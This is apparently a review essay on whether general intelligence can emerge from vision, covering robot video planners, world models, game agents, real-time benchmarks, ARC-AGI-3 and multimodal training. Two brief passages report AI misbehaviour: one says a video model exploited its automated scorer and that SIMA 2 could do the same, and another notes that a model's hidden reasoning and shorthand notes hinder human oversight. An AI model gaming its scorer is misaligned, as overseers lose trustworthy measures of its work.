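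The video model has 14 billion parameters and was built on Wan 2.1, an open-weight generator. Chen and colleagues trained it further on 1.4 million short clips, which took about two weeks on 128 high-end GPUs. Roughly three quarters of the clips show robots and the rest people. Robots usually move more slowly than people, so the researchers sped up the robot clips to match the time a person would take.

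The clip has to begin in the real scene, with the cup exactly where the camera saw it. To strengthen this link, the researchers ran the model both with and without the opening image at each denoising step and exaggerated the difference:

guided prediction = *p*(with image) + *w* · [*p*(with image) − *p*(without image)]

Here *p* is the model's prediction and *w* sets the strength of the effect. A similar term strengthens the link to the written instruction.

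For the main test, volunteers photographed their surroundings and proposed short tasks, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. Other people removed poor submissions and those resembling the usual tabletop exercises, leaving 100 tasks. Each model generated four clips per task, and outside annotators judged them.

| Model | Hand touches the right place | Goal reached at the end | Whole task done plausibly | No visible flaws |
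|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Video Planner | 87.3% | 63.2% | 59.3% | 44.0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 83.9% | 47.0% | 39.3% | 20.5% |
| Hunyuan | 68.7% | 27.3% | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2 | 45.3% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The planner was built by training Wan 2.1 further, so the difference between the first two rows is roughly what the extra training added. Wan 2.1 was already good at getting a hand to the right object, and the training mostly improved what happened after the hand got there.

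At least one of the planner's four clips showed the whole task in 82% of cases. Each clip succeeded 59.3% of the time on average, so the figure would have been 97% if all tasks were equally hard. The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, and generating more clips would help less than it would if all tasks were equally hard. A robot would also need a way to recognise a successful clip before following it.

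Chen and colleagues then ran the whole system on two real robots. They compared it with two vision-language-action models, π0 and OpenVLA, without training either one further. The totals below add up the trials for the individual tasks.

| Robot and tasks | Large Video Planner | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered gripper, standard tasks | 14 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Two-fingered gripper, unfamiliar objects or scenes | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
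| Humanoid robot with a dexterous hand | 34 of 60 | not tested | not tested |

The most interesting row is the second, which covers two picking tasks. The planner had succeeded at these 8 times out of 20 under standard conditions, so unfamiliar surroundings lowered its success rate fairly little. π0 went from 4 out of 20 to 1 out of 40. The samples are small, and π0 is a 2024 model that might have done much better after some training on this robot. Still, the result suggests that knowledge from video can carry over to a robot in situations its developers did not prepare it for.

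The dexterous hand swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts, opened a door in six of ten, and opened a box in only two of ten. A robot this unreliable isn't ready for use in a home or factory.

### Speed, contact and errors in the plan

The planner takes several minutes on one GPU to generate a three-second clip. If it takes three minutes, the robot spends 60 times as long planning as moving, and someone may move the cup before the robot acts.

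The robot also follows the clip without checking whether the real scene still matches it, which engineers call open-loop control. If a finger slips off the door handle, the hand finishes the movement in the air. Open-loop control leaves out the comparison and revision in Du's loop, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't good enough for dexterous tasks.

Contact is a problem because a clip shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. The system passes on positions and joint angles, but no forces. A one-centimetre error in a fingertip's position could make the hand miss the cup or crush it. Video generators also did very badly on collisions in the Principia tests, so their plans are probably least reliable during contact.

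Errors can enter at every step. The clip may be wrong, the hand-tracking network may track the hand incorrectly even in a good clip, and a two-fingered gripper may be unable to copy what a five-fingered hand did. Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If each three-second stage of a plan came out right 59.3% of the time, independently of the others, a three-stage plan would be entirely right only 21% of the time.

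Du answers that a visual plan only has to preserve the differences that affect what the robot should do, and a separate controller can handle the precise movements. The plan can get the reflection on the kettle wrong, for example, as long as it puts the handle on the correct side. This seems right, though the controller then needs live feedback, which Chen and colleagues' system lacks.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

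Du co-wrote two papers on how robots can learn from their mistakes. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SILVR. It also plans with generated video, but it gets the movements from an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two successive frames and infers which action leads from one to the other.

The researchers trained both models on demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, then gave them 12 new ones. In each round, the robot made 30 attempts, and the researchers trained the models further on only the successful ones before the next round. The table gives the average success rate as a percentage.

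| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVR, successes identified by the simulator | 14.7 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| SILVR, successes identified by a vision-language model | 17.0 | 24.4 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.4 |
| Imitating actions directly, without video | 5.6 | 12.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 23.2 |

SILVR tripled its success rate, and it didn't need a perfect judge. But in a longer run, it gained little after the fifth round. Luo and colleagues suspect that the robot had settled on one way of doing each task and kept collecting similar experiences. The method also needs some initial successes, so it can't improve on a task the robot always fails.

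The team tested whether a real robot arm could push a cup or open a drawer of a colour it had not trained on. The robot improved over the rounds when the researchers combined their small video model with a larger one trained on internet video. With the small model alone, it struggled to improve and sometimes got worse. This supports the idea that passive video gives a robot a useful start, but pushing an orange cup after practising with red and green ones is a very small step towards doing unfamiliar tasks.

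SILVR learns from what went well, while *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for actions whose effects the robot's world model is likely to get wrong. It starts from the premise that a world model has to be accurate about bad actions as well as good ones. For example, a robot that has seen only successful pours can't predict what happens if it tips the jug too fast.

The obvious approach is to ask the world model where it is uncertain, but its estimates of its own errors are least reliable in situations it has rarely encountered. The researchers get round this by splitting the prediction in two. If *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s*′ the next state, then for a given state and action

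*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *s*′)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the next state is, whatever the robot does. A model can learn this from ordinary video with no record of actions. The second factor is how likely it is that this action caused the change, which is often easier to judge than the full outcome. To tell that an arm pulled a drawer, a network only needs to look at the gripper and the drawer, not the rest of the kitchen.

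The method uses these factors to choose what to try next:

1. A video model proposes several plausible future states.
2. An inverse model works out an action that should lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts what each action would really do.
4. The robot carries out the action for which the prediction differs most from the proposed state, and the result becomes new training data.

A robot that only looked for surprises could keep watching television static, which is always unpredictable, and learn nothing. Liu and colleagues tested for a similar weakness in a simple grid world by adding floor tiles that changed colour at random. The tiles made the forward predictions less accurate but hardly affected the inverse model, which had learned to use only the relevant parts of the scene.

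Across nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as the alternatives, and robots trained with the improved world models performed about 22% better. In the grid world, the method did about as well as an ideal one that knew the true errors in advance, but the program chose from a pool of 20,000 recorded sequences instead of exploring freely. None of the tasks used a real robot, which could break something if an experiment were badly chosen.

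Both methods close Du's loop in a limited way. They still have to add new experience without catastrophic forgetting, and neither paper's main results include a test of whether the robot remains good at its earlier tasks.

### Virtual worlds as training grounds

Practice with a real robot is slow, and someone has to reset the objects between attempts. An alternative is an interactive world model, which generates the next moment of a scene in response to each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, starts from a written description or an opening image and then responds to keyboard and mouse input.

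Its successor, Genie 4, came out in late October 2026 and has characters that can talk. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it is Google's first real-time world model to generate its own audio, and that only selected testers have access. According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Gemini models work in the background to keep the simulation consistent. Because a language model helps with this, Genie 4 is weak evidence for intelligence from vision alone.

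Long sessions still contain visible errors, and Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). A person exploring for fun may not mind if a crate changes shape, but a robot in training may learn to rely on something that never happens outside the simulation. A generated world can also be wrong in the same way every time, in which case more practice would make the robot worse.

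DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent, from November 2025, acts in such worlds. It receives 720p video frames and an instruction, and outputs key presses, mouse movements and, when useful, conversation (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It gets no hidden information from the game. The team trained a small Gemini model mainly on recordings of people playing games such as *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. From these it learned to find its way around, gather materials, use tools and menus, and build things.

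SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). It could also apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. The SIMA Team measured its performance in two games it had not trained on, *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. *ASKA* is the better test, because the underlying Gemini model's training data presumably included a great deal of text about *Minecraft*. The team also tried SIMA 2 in realistic worlds that Genie 3 had just generated, but assessed its general performance there only qualitatively.

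SIMA 2 can also practise without human players. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the attempt. SIMA 2 then trains on the results. This is close to Du's loop, but the quality of the training depends on the scorer, and SIMA 2 could learn to exploit the scorer, as the video model in *Wan-R1* did.

It is unclear how well these skills will carry over to robots. Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project, divides a robot's job into understanding what needs to be done and controlling its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 has practised the first of these. In a game, pressing one key may open a door, whereas a robot has to find the handle, grip it and turn it with the right force. SIMA 2's plans might therefore transfer quite well, but a robot would need to learn the movements elsewhere. DeepMind presents use in robots as a goal but reports no robot tests in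 its announcement. The developers also say that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks, has a short memory and sometimes misinterprets what it sees. These weaknesses would also matter for a robot working in a kitchen.

The SIMA team called SIMA 2 "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence" in its announcement, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. The team was describing its own company's product, and the white paper makes no such claim for any system. SIMA 2 also gets much of its reasoning from Gemini, so it could be a step towards AGI without showing that vision is the way to get there.

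### When, where and how closely to look

Zhuang Liu proposes that the key test of visual intelligence is whether a system can learn when to look, where to look and how much detail it needs. Most current systems leave these decisions to the user, who takes a photograph, uploads it and explains why it matters. Liu points out that a robot or a laboratory assistant can't depend on people to do this all day.

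Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze and jump to a new point several times a second. A machine could save computation in the same way. If a model cuts images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, one 720p frame contains 3,600 patches. A copy of the frame shrunk to 320 × 180 pixels needs only 225, and a full-detail view of one 160 × 160 area adds 100, for a total of 325 patches, or 9% of the original. If the model compares every patch with every other, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 120. This is only useful if the full-detail view covers the part of the frame that contains the important detail.

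Researchers have measured part of this ability with still images. In 2023, Penghao Wu and Saining Xie published V\*Bench, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision-language model, got 55% right. Wu and Xie's system, which used a language model to guide a search for the relevant object and then enlarged it, got 75%. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 95.7% for o3, a model that could crop and enlarge an image while it reasoned. This is a big improvement on looking at the whole picture once, and it fits the finding in *Clipstral* that encoders given full images could barely detect small details.

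V\*Bench tests where a model looks and how closely, but it barely tests when, because a photograph doesn't change during the search. In these systems, a language model directs the search, whereas Liu hopes for a system built around vision. o3's success is compatible with his view that a model may learn where to look through scale, but OpenAI trained o3 to use its image tools, so the skill did not emerge only from watching the world.

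*World Action Verifier* measures a related ability, which is choosing the most informative action to collect experience for later training. Liu instead has in mind a system that looks again when it needs information immediately.

### Acting before the moment passes

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested timing, which still images leave out. They gave 12 AI models 50 tasks in which the screen keeps changing, such as winning an online auction, booking a cinema seat before it is taken, or steering a snake towards apples. Thirty were web tasks and 20 were games, and none involved robots. The models received one screenshot per second, with labels for anything they could click.

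The best success rate was 44%. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 36% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. Requiring every attempt to succeed is much stricter than pass@*k*, which needs only one success, and it suits situations where there is no second chance.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from time pressure, Tang and colleagues ran some of the models under three different clocks. The real clock kept running while the model was thinking. The paused clock stopped. The token clock ignored the speed of the company's servers and charged for the length of the model's reasoning instead. If the model generated *n* tokens before acting, the world moved on by

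Δ*t* = *n* / 64 seconds

so 320 tokens of thought cost five seconds. These are the success rates for two models that the researchers had set to reason at length:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Real clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks when the clock was paused. Faster servers would recover only part of the performance lost in real time, because the models also reasoned for too long. More reasoning helped every model when the clock was paused but could hurt when it was running. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42% to 58% with the clock paused but dropped from 16% to 8% in real time. In one board game with a ten-second limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking the coordinates and made its first decision after 12.5 seconds.

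Speed alone wasn't enough either. A model called Jev usually answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra had clear road to its right as a gap approached, but chose to wait for a second and crashed. In another task, the screen showed that a cancelled cruise could be booked again, but GPT-5.6 Sol moved on without closing it.

Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of all failures across the models to timing. The model thought for too long in 19% of all failures, acted or waited at the wrong moment in 13%, and missed a change in 9%. Many of the other failures had ordinary causes, such as clicking incorrectly.

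People had a success rate of 72% on the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 52.2%, compared with 7.3% for people, probably because people needed too long to read the unfamiliar rules.

The comparison on games is somewhat unfair to the models, because people watched a continuous display while the models received screenshots. An obstacle can appear and hit the player between two screenshots taken a second apart, and even a very intelligent model can't react to a frame it never received. A robot that looked once a second could similarly miss a cup falling, so it would need either more frequent images or a way to predict when to look.

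## The roles of language and the other senses

Developers can combine vision with language in three ways. They can attach vision to a finished language model, train a system to see and add words later, or train on both from the start. The first is the most common, and it produced the systems that played against the clock in Realtime-Bench, which were language models that also accept pictures. Kataoka and colleagues want vision to be more than an attachment to a language model, but they leave open whether it should come first or develop together with the other signals.

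### How a picture reaches a language model

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version of the attached design. The visual encoder turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 vectors, one for each patch. In the paper's smallest encoder, each vector has 1,536 numbers. A small network called an adapter converts each vector into the 4,096 numbers that the language model, Llama-3 8B, uses for a word.

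The training data are questions and answers about pictures. The researchers first trained only the adapter, then the adapter and the language model together, and left the encoder unchanged throughout. The loss is the usual one for predicting tokens, with the picture and the question added to the input:

*L* = − Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *h*₁, …, *h*₂₅₆, *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *h*₁ to *h*₂₅₆ are the converted patches, *q* is the question and *y*ₜ is the correct token at position *t* of the answer.

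A correct answer can come from any part of this system. If someone uploads a photograph of a banana and asks what colour it is, the language model can say "yellow" without using the picture. The encoder may also have learned from captions, as CLIP did, so the visual part can depend on language too. Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to tell which abilities come from visual experience. The hidden prompt rewriter causes the same difficulty in tests of Veo 3.

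Researchers can separate the parts by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

### Changing the encoder

Fan and colleagues, including white paper coauthor Zhuang Liu, kept the language model fixed and asked whether an encoder needs captions. They used DINOv2's method to train one family of encoders on two billion web images without captions, and trained a CLIP family on the same images with captions. Then they attached each encoder to Llama-3 8B and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

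CLIP mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. The image-only encoders kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size in the experiment, and from 5 billion they could beat CLIP on average. At 2 billion they were still behind, mainly because they were bad at reading text and charts, so Fan and colleagues retrained the 2-billion-parameter model on only the images that contained text.

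| Encoder with 2 billion parameters | All questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Image-only, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Image-only, the 50.3% containing any text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Image-only, the 1.3% showing charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Each image-only encoder saw two billion examples, so the one in the last row went through its 26 million images about 77 times. It still had the best average, although its score on general questions fell by about two points. This is good evidence for Deva Ramanan's view that careful selection can replace scale, at least for a particular set of skills.

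The experiment shows that an encoder can do without captions, but not that a system can do without language, because this one used language in several other ways. The images contain writing. They came from MetaCLIP, a collection whose images were selected by their captions, and a vision-language model picked out the charts and documents. Llama-3, a language model, produced the answers. The best caption-trained encoder in the paper, Google's SigLIP 2, also scored slightly higher than the best image-only one, 62.0 to 59.9, though it had trained on more than five times as many examples.

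Yuki Asano's plan is closer to how a child learns, with vision first and words later. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) tries this order on a small scale. Its models learn to match words to images from 2,441 hours of English-language video, recorded by cameras worn by 48 children. Some encoders had trained on 1.7 billion internet images and others only on frames from the children's cameras. How well the models learned words depended on the encoder, which fits Asano's expectation that good vision makes language easier to add. But matching words to objects is a very early step in learning a language.

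### Changing the language model

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text, with no images, and then attached a visual encoder to each. Most of these models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens.

Reasoning text, which covered code, mathematics and science, made the models better at visual questions, and the benefit grew until such text made up about 75% of the mixture. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. In a search over mixtures, the best had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The differences were small, with average scores between 30.7 and 32.7.

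The researchers repeated the test with three encoders to see whether this result depended on the encoder. More reasoning text helped by a similar amount with all three on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, but the pattern varied by encoder on questions that mostly needed accurate perception. Removing perception examples from the later visual training did the most damage to reading text and answering general questions. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from the language model's training on text, while perception depends more on the encoder and the visual training.

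Their largest experiment doesn't fit this division between reasoning and perception very well. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with much more reasoning text. That model scored 2.7 points higher on general questions and 2.1 higher on text and charts, the two groups that supposedly depend on perception. It gained only 0.7 and 0.3 points on the two groups that supposedly depend on reasoning. In a separate test of the smaller models, training entirely on code reasoning doubled the share of explanations that another AI model judged sound, but only from 4.5% to 9.5%. Text clearly teaches a model something useful for visual questions, but the line between reasoning and perception is probably much less sharp than the paper's summary suggests.

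This is still awkward for the vision-first approach. If code and mathematics supply part of what people call visual reasoning, a system that learns from video has to get that part from somewhere else. The experiments don't rule out that it could, since they involved no video and all the test questions were in words.

### Training on words and pictures together

Joint training avoids having to decide which comes first. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a single network learns to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images and video frames. The total loss is

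*L* = *L*(text) + 3 · *L*(images)

Learning from raw video did not make the network worse at language when it was trained on about 520 billion tokens of text and as many visual tokens. It predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a network trained on text alone, though it did slightly worse on a different collection of notes. Captioned images did more harm than video. Tong and colleagues suspect that the harm came from the wording of the captions, which is unlike normal prose, rather than from the pictures.

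Text in turn improved the network's images, although image-generation tests use written prompts and so partly measure language. The video results are more relevant to the white paper. The researchers trained networks to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Networks trained on half navigation data and half ordinary video did better than those trained on the same total amount of navigation data alone. In another test, the network needed only about 1% navigation data in its training mixture to do well. Ordinary video evidently taught it much of what it needed to know about moving through space.

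Tong and colleagues also measured how the best amount of training data grows with the computing budget *C*:

text: data ∝ *C*^0.53  images: data ∝ *C*^0.63

A budget 100 times as large would call for about 11 times as much text but 18 times as many visual tokens. They estimate that growing a network from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would increase its need for visual data, relative to text, 51-fold. This agrees with Liu's guess that vision needs far more data and computing than language, though it doesn't confirm his figure of 1,000 or more. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token narrowed the gap between the scaling exponents for vision and text from 0.10 to 0.05.

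The network started with some visual knowledge because, by default, it used a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder that had already learned from captions. When it worked from raw pixels without an encoder, it was clearly worse at generating images but only a little worse at answering questions about them.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, replaced the pretrained encoder with a single layer that converts image patches into vectors. They estimate that adding visual tokens equal to 30% of the text raises the total computing needed for the same performance on text by 16.9%. The models also got better at spatial problems posed entirely in words, which is the best evidence here that what a model learns from images can help it with tasks that contain none.

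But joint training can still be centred on language. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the loss counts errors only on the text tokens. A model trained this way never has to predict what a scene will look like, so it learns from pictures only what helps it predict words. Tong and colleagues' method also penalises errors in predicting images, so it is closer to what the white paper proposes.

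### Language-centred models and ARC-AGI-3

No system built mainly on vision has come close to the range of the leading language-centred models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open since the 1970s.

Mathematics suits systems that work in symbols, so a supporter of vision-first intelligence might expect them to struggle with visual puzzles, and for a while they did. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and how to win. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5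 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the history when it gets too long.

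| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made far more difference than effort. With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The games were not public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

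Whether this was a visual test for the model is also debatable. People see a coloured picture, but the organisers' usual setup gives a model rows of numbers, with each number representing the colour of one square. A language-centred system can therefore solve the puzzle without seeing it.

### Why both sides can cite VISTA

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the models pictures instead. Their harness stores every frame of the game, and the model can call up earlier frames, enlarge part of one, or look up the exact colour of a pixel. The model plans in ordinary sentences and keeps written notes. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5.0 raised its score on the 25 public games from 40.68 to a perfect 100. It used 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for first-time human players.

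Claude had a higher reasoning setting in the VISTA run than in the run that scored 40.68, so the harness may not account for all of the improvement. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because the researchers kept the reasoning effort fixed and added one feature at a time.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, frames as text | 13.33 |
| Frames as pictures | 47.32 |
| More time and actions allowed | 51.66 |
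| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Written notes | 70.05 |
| Visual memory and inspection | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.00 |

Supporters of vision can point out that the two largest gains came from showing the model pictures and from letting it look back at earlier ones. Choosing which frame to revisit and how closely to examine it is also much of what Liu asks of a visual system. Unlike other top systems, VISTA did this without writing a program to simulate each game.

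Supporters of language can reply that VISTA uses general-purpose models with no extra visual training, and that these models still reason in words. They can also cite the result most damaging to the visual interpretation, which is that the score stayed about the same when Han, Hu and colleagues put the text grids back into the finished harness. With the grids, the model needed slightly more actions and more than twice as many tokens.

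An exact record of the past therefore seems to matter more than whether it consists of pictures or numbers. Pictures may have helped so much at first partly because they are compact. One frame takes about 308 tokens as a picture and 4,000 as text, so a text-only model fills its memory much sooner.

This works only because a grid of flat colours can be written out as numbers without losing anything, whereas a photograph of a messy kitchen would lose a great deal. The researchers also drew the same games in 3D, which left the rules unchanged but made the scenes harder to read. VISTA's score fell to 84.12, and it took 20,640 actions, more than people had needed for the originals. Vision still appears to be a weak point, even for a model that can work out the rules.

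Han, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both models may have been trained on the public games, since the games came out first.

### Visual tasks that these models still fail

BabyVision gives a more direct measure of the weakness. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 39 of its puzzles, which involve finding the way through a maze or following one line through a tangle. The model got 41.0% right with a minimal harness and 63.2% when VISTA let it zoom in. These puzzles involve no game history, so the improvement came from looking more closely. Moving scenes are difficult too, and people did far better than the best model at the games in Realtime-Bench.

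Supporters of vision-first intelligence can fairly say that such models reason much better than they see, but basing their argument on these failures would be risky. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 99.9% within a year, and GPT-6 Astra may already do better on BabyVision than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Also, no vision-first system could take most of these tests.

### Reading a model's reasoning

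Language also has the practical advantage of being readable by people. VISTA records its plans in sentences, along with the frames it requested, so an observer can check what it viewed before each move. A generated video is less helpful because it may not show how the model reached its answer, according to the studies of Wan2.2.

Reasoning in words can be hard to follow too. Astra's best score depended on a reasoning state that ARC Prize could not see. With the standard harness, its visible notes included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a list of changes to two mechanisms in one game. Someone with the game open could decode this, but it explains little. Reasoning in images is probably harder for people to oversee than reasoning in plain sentences, but words lose that advantage if people can't see them or if the model writes in its own shorthand.

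### Robots that walk without seeing

Ramanan wants to add sensory information that neither pictures nor text provide. He points out that most demonstrations of walking robots, including acrobatic ones, use control programs that take no camera input and rely on proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, this can mean a few dozen numbers at a time, such as the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of the body, whereas a single 720p frame contains almost 2.8 million colour values. A small, fast program can easily process the proprioceptive readings, which is useful when a foot slips.

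Ramanan has heard roboticists say that vision is the least important sense for a robot. He disagrees, because a camera provides much more information about the physical world than the other senses do. A robot without a camera detects a staircase by walking into it and has no warning of a hole. Blind robots show that a machine can control its body well without sight, which is a problem mainly for anyone who thinks skilled action has to start with vision. A robot that has to find a clean cup still needs to know what is beyond its feet.

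### Touch and sound

Touch provides some of the information a camera misses. A person can find the right key in a pocket by feel, and a robot following a generated video could use touch sensors in its fingers to detect when it is about to crush a cup.

Some touch sensors are cameras in disguise. GelSight, one of Ramanan's examples, is a soft pad with a camera behind it and lights at several angles. When an object presses into the pad, the brightness at each point of the surface is roughly

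*I* = *k* · (*n* · *l*)

where *k* is how reflective the surface is, *n* is the direction it faces and *l* is the direction of the light. The sensor knows *l*. That leaves three unknowns, *k* and the two angles that define *n*, so three lights give enough equations to solve for them. Putting the directions together gives the shape of the dent. Computer vision researchers can therefore work on touch with methods they already have.

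Sound carries information from behind the robot and from inside closed objects. The robot can also hear a glass filling, because the pitch rises, even when its hand hides the water.

Ramanan's more theoretical argument is that several senses together can make learning more efficient. Suppose a robot has to tell full milk cartons from empty ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Its camera gives the right answer 70% of the time and the force sensor in its wrist 80%. If their errors are independent, the chances are:

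both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
both wrong: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

When the two agree, they are right 0.56 / 0.62 = 90% of the time. The robot can use those cases as training examples without anyone labelling them. Two cameras side by side would help much less, because the same carton would probably mislead both.

Ramanan complains that most "multimodal" systems are really models of one kind of data with adapters for the others, and he would like them to be trained on raw signals from several senses at once. The joint training experiments of Tong and Wu used words and pictures, and Tong's also used video and robot movements written as text, but neither included touch or sound. Most online video comes with sound, but the web has no comparable supply of touch data, and Ramanan accepts that touch sensors are still hard to produce at scale.

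David Fouhey takes "multimodal" to include scientific instruments and even equations. His colleagues can check an estimate of temperatures in the Sun's outer atmosphere by using atomic physics to calculate the X-rays it implies, then comparing these with what another instrument recorded. If the two differ, the cause could be an error in the estimate, a spectral line missing from the model or a wrong assumption about which elements are present. Fouhey says scientists still do most of this work by eye and by hand.

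## What would count as evidence of visual general intelligence

The white paper ends with the question of what evidence would convince researchers that intelligence has begun to arise from vision. Kataoka and colleagues say that better scores on a fixed set of visual tasks would not be enough. They list seven things to look for but don't say how to measure any of them. The table lists a suggested measurement and the nearest existing test for each.

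| Criterion | Possible measurement | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Share of problems solved in one try, on kinds of task absent from training | Usable: the big video reasoning suite holds out 50 kinds of task |
| Lasting and revisable knowledge | After an hour away, how many unchanged objects the system still places correctly, and how many moved ones it updates after one look | Partial: WorldMemBench, with clips of under a minute |
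| Creative and counterfactual reasoning | Number of different, workable, uncopied designs; error in predicting a scene after one property changes | Partial: exact for symbols, rough for images |
| Information seeking | Number of looks or actions before a correct answer, compared with a person | Partial: V\*Bench for photographs, ARC-AGI-3 for grid games |
| Continual adaptation | After 100 days of video, the gain on new tasks and the loss on tasks from the first day | Weak: mostly labelled pictures |
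| Physical consistency | Difference between two quantities that should be equal | Usable: Principia, though it can confuse missing objects with bad physics |
| Reliable action | Share of unfamiliar tasks that a robot completes in all of ten attempts | Weak: small trials that differ from one laboratory to the next |

Continual adaptation is probably the hardest to test. CLEAR, a 2021 benchmark that Deva Ramanan co-wrote, gives models photographs from a ten-year period to classify, in the order people took them. But it supplies labels and divides the decade into stages, while the system Yuki Asano wants would get neither. No established test seems to cover months of unlabelled video.

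One system would have to pass all seven tests. Seven systems that each passed one would be close to what Kataoka and colleagues already describe, where the components exist but nobody has combined them. The criteria can also conflict. For example, the video model with the best memory for static scenes started fewer than a third of the events it was supposed to show. A similar list elsewhere in the paper includes efficiency and leaves out action, so the choice of criteria isn't quite settled.

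### What would count against the hypothesis

Kataoka and colleagues set no passing score for any criterion, and since they don't define AGI, nobody can say how far a system that met all seven would still be from it. The wider field also lacks a generally accepted empirical test for AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a threshold. By contrast, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage propose ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

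The Kataoka group's central hypothesis says only that visual intelligence "may emerge" when its three training objectives come together. No failed experiment could refute this, because a supporter could always ask for more data or a better way of combining the three. The paper's conclusion also leaves room for an approach that nobody has imagined yet. That is reasonable in a research agenda, but it means that evidence can only count against narrower predictions, ideally with the terms fixed in advance:

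- **Combining objectives helps.** Researchers could train models on one, two and all three objectives with equal computing power, at several sizes. If the combination never beat the best single objective on new kinds of task, there would be little reason to think that the combination matters.
- **Visual examples can teach new tasks.** A model could receive three solved examples of an unfamiliar task, or three from the wrong task. If the right examples helped no more than the wrong ones, even in much larger models, visual in-context learning would be in trouble.
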